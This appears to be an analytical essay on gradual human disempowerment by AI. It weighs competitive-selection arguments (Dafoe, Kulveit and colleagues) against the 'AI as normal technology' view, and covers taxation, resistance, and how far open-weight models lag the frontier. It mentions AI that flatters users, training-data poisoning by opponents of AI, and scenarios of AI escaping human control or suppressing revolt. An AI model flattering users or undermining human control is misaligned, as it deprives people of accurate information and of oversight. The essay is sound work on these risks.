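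Even between states, rivalry can favour different forms of organisation. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* argues that international competition produces large, decentralised empires where states are thinly spread, and larger but more centralised states where they are densely packed. If so, predicting how states will organise themselves requires knowing the setting in which they compete. For AI, people partly create that setting through export controls, patents and alliances.

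Dafoe also warns that stories about selection are easy to invent and hard to refute. If firms run by AI take over an industry, someone can say that automation made them competitive, and if firms with human managers survive, the same person can say that customers' trust did. Evolutionary biologists face the same difficulty when they guess what a bone or a colour is for. To avoid it, a believer in selection has to say beforehand which arrangement will win, against which rivals and within roughly how many years. Levine and Wright criticised Cohen for having no mechanism. Dafoe supplies one, but he still has to show in each case that selection operated and that people didn't adopt the winning arrangement for some unrelated reason.

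### How quickly a disadvantage adds up

Some more invented figures show how large the competitive disadvantage has to be. Suppose half of the world's economic output comes from restrained actors, who keep people in charge of important decisions, and half from unrestrained actors, who don't. The restrained ones grow more slowly by a constant rate *g* (for gap) each year. Then, after *t* years, the odds of restrained against unrestrained output are:

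odds after *t* years = starting odds × e^(−*gt*)

Here e is about 2.718. Growth that both groups share cancels out, so only the gap between their growth rates matters. With a gap of 2% a year and an even start, the odds after 20 years are e^(−0.4), or about 0.67 to 1, which leaves the restrained actors with about 40% of the total. With a gap of 30% a year, the odds are e^(−6), and the restrained actors' share is about 0.25%.

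| Yearly gap | Restrained share after 20 years | Years until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | never |
| 2% | 40% | 230 |
| 10% | 12% | 46 |
| 30% | 0.25% | 15 |

So the argument depends on how large the economic cost of restraint is, not just on whether there is one. A society that falls behind by 2% a year could keep the arrangements it likes for several generations and remain a large part of the world economy. At 30% a year, restrained actors would fall below a hundredth of the economy in less than 20 years.

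A rule can stop the restrained share from falling if it removes the gap. For example, governments might tax every firm that drops human review, setting the tax equal to what the firm saves. The restrained share still wouldn't recover. If the tax came in after ten years of a 30% gap, the restrained actors would stay at about 5%, whereas the same tax at the start would have kept them at half.

The formula measures countries' shares of the world total, not how rich they are. If restrained countries grow by 2% a year and unrestrained ones by 32%, the restrained countries will be about one and a half times as rich after twenty years, even though their share will have fallen almost to zero. A small country in that position could keep its way of life if nobody bought or conquered it. The Amish manage something like this, but they live inside a powerful state that protects them.

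The decline might also be less smooth than the formula suggests. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that can employ people, machines or both. Under one assumption about how capability affects production, firms mix the two and gradually reduce their share of people. Under another, each firm is either all human or all machine, and a modest improvement in AI can make machine production cheaper and put the human firms out of business together. The number of human-run firms would then give little warning, since it might hardly change until just before they failed.

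### Why institutions serve people at all

The theory of selection explains how arrangements spread, but not why the winning ones should be worse for people. Since the Industrial Revolution, competition between firms and states has coincided with higher wages, longer lives and wider voting rights. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain why AI could end this. They say economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned with human interests, meaning they give people roughly what they want, and that two kinds of control keep them that way.

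The first kind is explicit control, which people exercise on purpose by, for example, voting, going on strike or boycotting a company. The second is implicit control, which exists because institutions need human work and thought to function. A factory owner who cares nothing for his workers still has to keep them fed and healthy enough to work. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control matters more than people realise, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. Replacing people with AI removes implicit control directly, and it also weakens explicit control because strikes lose their power.

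### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States economy, and that workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. These figures are connected because wages let people buy things like coffee, and farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because people can pay. If AI does the work, workers stop receiving that money unless someone redirects it to them, and companies have less reason to make what workers would have bought.

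Several incentives push firms in this direction. Training a human expert takes years, but a company can copy an AI system as soon as it has the computers to run it. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes, few of which apply to AI. And people stop preparing for jobs they expect AI to take. If students believe AI will soon do all translation, fewer will study languages, so employers will find fewer translators and turn to AI sooner.

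*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies that replace even their managers with AI. Nobody wants to surrender authority, but refusing "courts immediate economic disadvantage". The early results may look encouraging. 80,000 Hours points out that a trading firm that adopts AI first makes money and doesn't experience a loss of power, and its competitors see the profits and follow.

This may not require fully autonomous AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, argues that workers will first face competition from teams of people and AI. A person in such a team may accept a distorted picture of the facts from the chatbot, or approve a decision that doesn't fit their own values. If these teams are still faster and cheaper than people working alone, competition will spread their way of working along with its faults. This is a hypothesis about competition.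 Chatbot conversations can show that the faults occur, but they can't show that the teams outcompete people working alone.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas and habits that spread from person to person. Some spread because they help people, like a good recipe, and others because they exploit a weakness, like a frightening rumour. Until now, both kinds have needed people to carry them, so a religion that told its followers to stop eating, for example, would not have lasted long. This limited how harmful a successful idea could be.

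AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas too. An early example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. Sydney did little harm, but it is a cultural pattern that survives partly because machines reproduce it easily. The worry is that harmful ideas could spread this way without the limit that human carriers used to impose, and faster than people could learn to resist them.

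### The state

A government needs people to pay taxes, fight and carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. It also gave ordinary officials some power. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a dictator who expects many soldiers to refuse will hesitate to give the order. If AI systems generate the tax revenue, watch the streets and operate the weapons, the government no longer depends on people's willingness to do these things. Kulveit and colleagues, like Keller, point to governments funded by oil revenue as a partial precedent.

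States also have strong reasons to make these replacements. An AI official works at night, takes no bribes and doesn't build a faction of supporters. A country that refuses may fall behind one that accepts. Dafoe's theory applies most directly here, because no law stands above rival states. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that a country whose defences depend on AI could not remove it later without endangering itself.

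### Losing influence and losing everything

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking say in what happens. They compare this with many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In the absolute kind, people struggle to get what they need. For instance, AI companies might bid up the price of land and electricity until many households can't afford them, even though the economy is growing fast.

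The growth figures above describe a relative loss. A group that ends up one and a half times richer but with a quarter of one percent of world output hasn't lost anything it used to own. It becomes worse off in absolute terms only if rivals can outbid it for something scarce that it needs, or if they take what it has.

Neither kind has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way to get it back. Dependence on AI is not enough. Most city dwellers depend completely on farmers, but they can still vote on farm policy, and some of them could learn to farm.

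Whether people could take their work back depends partly on whether they still know how to do it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study of doctors who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. After twelve weeks of using AI to help, the doctors detected 21% fewer growths when it was switched off. The paper also builds a mathematical model on the assumptions that learning requires some existing skill and practice, and that people forget what they don't use. In the model, skill holds up while AI is moderately capable but collapses once AI passes about 0.85 on the model's capability scale. Reserving a fifth of tasks for people working without AI preserves most of their skill.

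The threshold comes from the model's equations, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. But the remedy is concrete and illustrates the problem of competition. A hospital that reserved a fifth of examinations for unaided doctors would lose some speed and accuracy on them in return for skills that might matter years later. A rival could avoid that loss and hope never to need the skills. A health ministry could remove that temptation by requiring the same of every hospital.

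### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that if AI damages one part of society, another part will correct it. People often assume this because the government can tax companies that stop paying wages, and voters can replace a government that behaves badly. But influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. The incentive to replace people also exists in every institution at once, so the government may be automating its own offices when it is supposed to be restraining companies.

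The other reason is that a rescue can move the problem somewhere else. They call this shifting the burden, and their main example is redistribution. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This repairs the economic damage, but the government now supports its citizens instead of relying on their taxes. It has less reason to listen to them, and it can threaten to stop the payments. Their welfare depends on the state's goodwill just when AI is making the state less dependent on them.

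Reducing one risk can increase another. A government that polices AI-made propaganda gains power over what citizens read. Giving voters more direct control would restrain the government, but also leave it more exposed to whatever AI persuades voters to believe.

Redistribution still has a purpose, because people without wages need an income, and a government that has stopped needing their taxes could mistreat them whether or not it paid them one. But payments that a government must renew each year provide weak security. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) proposes that the state use a tax on AI to give everyone a sum of money once, require them to invest it, and allow them to spend only the returns. People would then own the investment and wouldn't have to ask for a new payment every year.

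Kulveit pointed out to Davidson that property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson answered that this is already true today. Another participant noted that someone who loses her savings can still work for a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing. A determined government could seize everyone's investments, but it would have to do so openly, which is politically harder than letting a yearly payment fall behind prices. So Davidson's scheme reduces the shifted burden but doesn't remove it.

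### Would anyone stay in charge?

Davidson's more basic objection is that people would still own the companies, land and computers even if nobody earned a wage, so the income from AI would go to people, who could have AI systems invest it for them. He therefore expects power to become extremely concentrated among a few owners and officials, and finds it hard to see why those few would lose power too. If their AI systems do what they want and tell them the truth, the systems will warn them when their power is at risk.

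He adds that such a small group should be able to cooperate. Their situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. But the leaders of two countries and a few companies would deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish the others for cheating, which can make keeping the agreement worthwhile. Davidson guesses that, if developers learn to make AI reliably do what people want, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

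Davidson then makes the opposing case. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms selling products based on their models. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies don't want their products to warn people about the harm the industry is doing. Two governments want an agreement, but each would need to inspect how the other trained its AI, and neither will allow it for fear of losing secrets. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, although he still considers such large changes unlikely.

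Kulveit doubts that people with formal power would keep real power. English kings once had a large say in what customs duties to collect and how to spend them. The modern tax office still bears the king's name, but he has almost no influence over it. Another participant objected that kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later drove out James II, and the kings who gave up their remaining powers without a fight knew what had happened to those who resisted. The objection is fair, and although the history shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, it is poor evidence that people lose power without anyone fighting over it.

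David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, uses the English aristocracy as his example instead. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he asked how landowners could own the land, have all the political connections and still mostly miss out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Barnett uses the same example to reassure, since few people regret that aristocrats lost influence. The example supports Duvenaud's point that owners can fall behind during rapid change, but it is less reassuring than Barnett suggests, because factory owners and, eventually, workers gained what the aristocrats lost. If AI systems replaced everyone, there might be no other group of people to gain.

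For most people, the disagreement between Davidson and Kulveit matters less than it first appears, because someone without shares or office loses influence in both accounts. They disagree about who could prevent this loss. If Davidson is right, a few dozen powerful people will be able to choose other arrangements for a long time, and everyone else will need to persuade or compel them. In Kulveit's account, even those few would lose their positions by choosing any alternative.

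### Is this determinism?

In *Position*, the version of the paper they published at a machine learning conference, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) say that gradual disempowerment "could lead" to an irreversible loss of influence. In the longer version they write that "we do believe it is currently possible to intervene", and they wouldn't propose remedies if they thought the outcome fixed. Two descriptions of the paper make it sound more deterministic than this. Wiblin's summary of the interview describes it as arguing that AI able to do all human work "inevitably leads" to gradual disempowerment, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls its account "essentially technologically deterministic".

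They suggest measuring the problem first, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and what share of national income goes to AI, counted separately from wages and profits. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI systems' ownership of assets, and developing AI delegates that bargain for ordinary people as quickly as other AI systems bargain for companies. But they admit nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies gain more from evading a rule when the activity it forbids is more valuable, and countries with strict rules may lose ground to those without them.

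Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that people will probably lose their influence if AI can replace them and rivals don't bind one another. Marx's remark about the steam-mill doesn't include the second condition. Kulveit and colleagues are closer to Dafoe, whom they cite, and both leave room for choice in whether rivals bind one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), how unchecked evolutionary competition could produce ever more complex forms of organisation while gradually eliminating what people value.

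Assadi names three things that could in principle stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many countries, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. If defence had that advantage, a small country could protect itself cheaply against a much larger one. It could then grow slowly and keep human judges and ministers, and its shrinking share of the world economy would be disappointing but not dangerous. Assadi finds it hard to see how, without any of the three, the world could avoid an outcome that almost nobody would choose.

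Coordination has to be very broad if the gap in growth rates is large. Suppose countries with 95% of the world economy agree to keep people in charge, and the remaining 5% refuse and grow 30% a year faster. The members' combined economy starts out 19 times as large, but the refusers catch up in less than ten years. If the gap is 2%, catching up takes about 147 years. The members could narrow the gap, for example by refusing to sell advanced chips to countries outside the agreement.

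## The case that use, ownership and rules stay open

The argument from competition assumes that firms and governments can remove people from their decisions soon after AI makes that possible, and that they gain a lot by doing so. Several writers doubt one or both assumptions. Some expect markets to keep people in charge and others think markets would push them out, but they all think people will still have a great deal to decide once the capability exists.

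### From invention to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and through many people's decisions. They separate four stages. Invention produces a new method, innovation turns it into a product, adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is its wider spread, which may require new laws and new ways of running a firm. In World Bank conference slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the stages with language models (invention), code editors built on them (innovation), individuals who make simple apps with AI (adoption) and "extreme personalization" (diffusion).

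Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to go slowly. Elsewhere, organisations cause the delay. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed hiring and training.

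People also settle deployment and governance in these later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and harms come from using AI, so the long path from capability to effect offers "many points of leverage". Suppose a developer has a model that can assess welfare claims. Before the model can be used to refuse a claim, a software company has to build a product with it and a ministry has to buy that product. After a refusal, a court may have to decide whether it was lawful. Any of the three could insist that an official review the case.

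A slow process can still happen without anyone steering it. The accountancy profession could lose its human partners over twenty years without any firm being able to prevent it. Delay gives people time to act together, but they may not use it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, admit that the United States government is bad at the ordinary policymaking they recommend, and blame decades of accumulated veto points and procedure.

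### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A model might be able to run an electricity grid better than any engineer, but it has no power over the grid until somebody connects it to the switches. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They propose controlling how much power AI systems gain, for example by giving each system access only to what its task requires, shutting it down automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and auditing its work.

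They don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect that the reviewer would either approve everything without checking or make the firm lose to a competitor with a less safe system. This concedes much of the argument from competition, but they argue that other kinds of control slow firms down much less. A bank whose staff approve every loan might fall far behind its rivals, while one that lets AI decide routine loans and has staff audit a sample might hardly fall behind. If so, the yearly growth gap between restrained and unrestrained firms could be closer to 2% than to 30%.

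Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, much as many factory workers now monitor machines. They also expect markets to be the main force keeping people in control, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They cite self-driving car companies as evidence. Waymo was cautious and, by their account, has the best safety record, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind.

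This is good evidence about accidents, which are easy to notice, but weaker evidence about disempowerment. A bank could gradually stop following its human managers' decisions without making any mistake that a customer would see. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and Dafoe expects selection to be strongest between armed states.

### How the argument has held up

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so fast progress alone doesn't count against their view. They also distrust exam results as a guide to those effects, since passing the bar exam, for example, is weak evidence that a model can prepare a legal case. They look instead at how much people use AI, and for what.

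A survey they cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in August 2024. Most used it rarely, and its use accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. They add in their 2025 guide that a majority of American doctors reported using AI, but this included chores such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

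These figures are old for a fast-moving field, but the American economy still looked fairly ordinary in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan report the journalist Derek Thompson's assessment that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. This fits their prediction that economic effects would lag well behind capability. The lag may be much shorter in some industries, since programmers can test code in seconds, whereas a hospital may need months to find out that a diagnostic tool doesn't work.

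A slow start is also weak evidence of how far a technology will eventually spread. Fisher and Severini report that in 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of predictions of ever-faster progress, forecast that internet use would level off at around 72%. It has passed 90% in the United States.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools, including AI, than on biology. Even if they are right about persuasion,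 disempowerment doesn't require anyone to act against their own interests, because a firm may gain every time it hands a decision to AI.

According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan also said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. But a product launch alone wouldn't show that people had changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its slower "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after they were first offered.

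They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself without much human help. They don't expect this to remove the later delays, because a model can't shorten a drug trial or a court case by improving its own design. But if self-improvement greatly speeds up progress, governments and firms will have less time to adapt.

Thompson accepts their argument about jobs but not their view of the dangers. He thinks AI can bring risks that even its developers don't foresee, and that governments may therefore have to stop companies from selling some products.

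### Which rules remain available

Narayanan and Kapoor think some kinds of rules are less feasible than others. Their 2026 essay argues that rivals can match the most capable models within months, so a government that restricts a model's release gains only a little time. To gain more, it would have to license models and control what researchers publish, with stricter controls for each new generation of models. The United States once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

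Kapoor and Narayanan prefer what they call resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm wherever it comes from. For instance, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and governments can pay experts to look for weaknesses in the computers of schools and hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that slow diffusion gives no protection against attackers, who don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They are writing about misuse, but the same distinction applies to disempowerment. A single government can't prevent a capability from spreading abroad, but it can require its own benefits office to employ officials who review refusals.

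### Who decides what a machine is for

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson trust markets much less. In *Power and Progress* (2023) they argue that people with power decide whether a technology replaces workers or assists them, and who gets the gains. One of their examples is a dean named Herbert, who built a working windmill in twelfth-century Suffolk. The abbot of Bury St Edmunds, whose abbey profited from its own mills, had the power to decide who could own one, and he ordered Herbert to pull it down.

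Acemoglu and Johnson argue that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages, contrary to a common assumption. Employers decide whether to hire, and at what wage, based on how much one more worker would add. A warehouse run by robots may have very high output per employee, yet one more employee would add almost nothing. A tool that lets nurses do work that once required a doctor makes an extra nurse more valuable, but nurses gain only if they can bargain for a share of that value.

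The theory of directed technical change, which Acemoglu helped develop, explains how society can influence which kind of tool gets invented. Companies assign researchers to whatever they expect to be most profitable, so a change in customers' costs changes what inventors work on. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, studied an example from the American Civil War, when British mills lost most of their American cotton and turned to Indian cotton, which was harder to clean. British inventors soon patented many more machines for preparing it.

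Taxes can have the same effect as a cotton shortage. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that the United States taxes labour at roughly 25% and equipment and software at roughly 5%. In an invented example, a firm's bookkeeper earns $50,000 and software that can do her work costs $58,000. Before tax the bookkeeper is cheaper, but after tax she costs $62,500 and the software costs $60,900, so the firm replaces her. If the government taxed both at 15%, she would cost $57,500 and the software $66,700, and the firm would keep her. A developer that expected many firms to do the same would have more reason to build software that helps bookkeepers.

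However, the tax matters only while the two costs are close. If the software fell to $5,000, the government would need a 900% tax on it to make the bookkeeper competitive, even with no tax on her wages. A government that wants to redirect research this way therefore has to act before replacement becomes very cheap.

Workers' bargaining power can also have opposite effects. When a union wins higher wages, the employer has more reason to automate, but the union can keep its members involved by winning a say in how the employer uses machines. The Writers Guild of America sought such a say in its 2023 strike, and its contract bars studios from requiring writers to use AI.

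Acemoglu and Johnson's examples are mostly machines that took over some tasks and left others to people, who often moved on to new ones. AI that could do every task could do the new ones too. Cheaper labour or better tools might then delay the replacement of workers, but neither would give employers a lasting reason to hire them.

### Keeping people economically necessary

Drago wants developers to build tools that keep people economically necessary before full automation takes hold. He has a financial interest in this, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing one kind of tool he recommends. He cites renewable energy as a precedent. It once cost much more than fossil fuels, but governments and investors funded it anyway, and it became cheap enough to compete.

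Drago thinks researchers can influence the direction of AI because so few of them can advance the most capable models. Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars and raised the offer after he refused. Drago also expects automation to create what he calls a countermarket, in which workers at risk of being replaced pay for tools that help them stay employed, much as fast food helps create a market for weight-loss drugs.

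He suggests three kinds of product:

- Personal models, each trained on one person's knowledge and working only for that person.
- Cheap models that individuals and small firms run on computers they control.
- Narrow systems that are superhuman at one kind of problem, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Mechanize objects that full automation will undercut all of these. Suppose an AI system costs $10 an hour and a person costs $40. A team of the two costs $50 an hour, so it has to produce five times as much as the AI system alone to be worth hiring. If the system's cost falls to $1, the team has to produce 41 times as much. The person might still be worth her wage if she prevented an occasional $10,000 mistake, but only until a second AI system could catch the same mistakes for less.

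Drago answers that assistive tools will have more customers than automation, because there are more workers than employers. Their makers will therefore learn faster and cut prices sooner, as solar panel makers did. But an assistant and a replacement often run on the same underlying model, so improvements that workers pay for may also help the companies trying to replace them, whereas cheaper solar panels didn't make coal cheaper to mine. Personal models are better protected from this problem. A saleswoman's own model could have information about her customers that no general model has, though this advantage may last only until her employer records enough of her calls.

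Drago says he can't guarantee success, and he thinks the opportunity may close. He quotes Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, who estimates a roughly one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within twenty years. People earning so little couldn't pay for tools to save their jobs, so the countermarket would shrink when they needed it most.

His proposal may work better as a plan for ownership. Someone who owns an AI agent that earns money can keep receiving that income after her own work has lost its value. She would then depend on affordable computers to run the agent and on the law to protect her claim to it.

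### Resistance and reversal

Jedlička thinks writers on disempowerment leave out the people who would fight it. He examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He says both include only feedback that makes the danger worse. For example, when companies lay people off, the government needs their taxes less, so it becomes less willing to protect them. But the layoffs could also anger voters, who might elect a government that restricts AI.

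Jedlička can point to many past examples of resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today, people opposed to AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt the data that developers use for training. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ, so people might lose influence in one place and keep it in another.

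He doesn't predict that resistance will win. People whose income depends on the AI industry could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" against people AI has displaced, and some people may defend AI companions they have become attached to. A failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. The Luddites are a discouraging precedent, since the British government sent in troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

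Jedlička's criticism isn't entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether one institution might correct another and give reasons to doubt it. But their reasons are mainly about institutions' incentives, and he is right that a movement can change those incentives, as the suffrage movements did.

The best reply to him is that AI may weaken resistance, since strikers and disobedient soldiers have power only while somebody needs them. Jedlička reports that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to hold off a revolution. Drago is otherwise hopeful but agrees about this danger. He says that oil-funded governments that look after their people usually do so because citizens can credibly threaten their power, and that automated repression would remove this threat.

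AI might also help a government predict unrest. Revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them, but Jedlička thinks it conceivable that a sufficiently advanced AI with enough data could foresee them, and perhaps start them.

Jedlička concedes that societies may be unable to correct themselves when they face AI cognitively superior to people. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by the cases that turned out well. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but that doesn't show they will escape this one. His case for resistance is therefore strongest for the years when employers and armies still need large numbers of people. A movement that waits until they no longer do may have very little leverage, even if it has many supporters.

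### Belief as a cause

Jedlička argues that expecting powerful AI can change society before the AI arrives, and that a prediction may turn out false because it leads people to prevent what it describes. A prediction can also come true because people believe it. He cites Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, if enough legislators believe that nobody can influence AI, they won't try.

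Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for such beliefs in six hearings that a United States Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She went through about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, many from the technology industry, and grouped short passages by theme. Three ideas recurred among industry witnesses and senators: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies developing it serve the nation's values.

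William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described his company's choice as one between giving people time to adjust to its systems and building a very powerful one in secret and releasing it all at once. He left out the option of not building it, as does Mechanize's choice between hastening and waiting.

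Leach points out a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might stall it.

Her study shows that these ideas were common at the hearings, but it doesn't test whether they affected legislation. Blumenthal's remark may simply have been an accurate forecast. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of powerful models to get a licence, so he wanted strict rules despite his doubts about a pause. Congress did not pass the proposal that term, and we can't tell from the hearings alone whether a belief in inevitability was one of the reasons.

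Fisher and Severini are more concerned with the effect on developers. They trace the argument to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that superintelligent machines would bring such great advantages that people would do anything to build them first. Two companies might both prefer to spend another year on safety, but if each believes that the other will go ahead regardless, neither waits, and each sees the other's haste as proof that it was right. Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

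They don't measure how much of the race comes from this belief. Some surely comes from the prospect of ordinary profit, which would attract investors who had never heard of Vinge. Progress since they wrote in January 2025 has also weakened the sceptics' case that such AI may be far off. But their point about belief still holds, because two companies can be right that AI is coming and still hurry only because each expects the other to. An agreement that let each company check on the other could remove that reason to hurry.

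Comfortable beliefs can also do harm. A critic suggests in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. A government reassured by the essay might put off the preparations that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

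## How much the evidence of convergence covers

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that several companies can now build very similar AI, but they disagree about what the similarity proves. Barnett and colleagues believe humanity would have developed roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chose. A more modest reading is that companies working in the same decade, with the same chips and research papers, got similar results.

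### One capability, four descriptions

AI that writes working software can be described by its function, its design, the terms on which people can use it, or its effect on jobs.

The leading developers' models have clearly converged in what they can do. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index that combines many tests of ability, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are not far behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's business grow so fast.

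The leading AI systems have similar basic designs. All are large language models, which learn by predicting text, and nearly all use the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Their training differs more. The research group Epoch AI gives almost the same score to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released the following January. But it estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train its model. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

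Developers have not converged on terms of access. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models in one widely used ranking were closed, meaning only their developers held the weights, and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader at 60% of the price. None of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data. A public consortium in Switzerland, by contrast, trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

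Similar test scores can't show that different developers' models affect jobs in the same way, because the effect depends partly on how employers use them. A software company might hire fewer junior programmers because it uses a model, while a hospital that never employed any might use the same model to write its first scheduling program.

Kevin Kelly makes a related distinction in a discussion of the picture phone on his blog, The Technium. An invention can be inevitable in the sense that somebody will eventually build it, which Kelly thinks is true of almost everything, including jetpacks. Far fewer inventions are inevitable in the sense that most people will end up using them. The fact that several laboratories have similar models is evidence for the first kind of inevitability, but the social results depend on the second.

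### How far behind the followers are

The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how quickly others can match a leading developer. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

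Epoch AI used a more cautious method. For each day from January to late May 2026, it measured how far back it had to go to find a leading model that was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be higher than the earlier model's.

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for hacking, while Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a wider range.

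| Ability and date | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months (6 for the best American model) |
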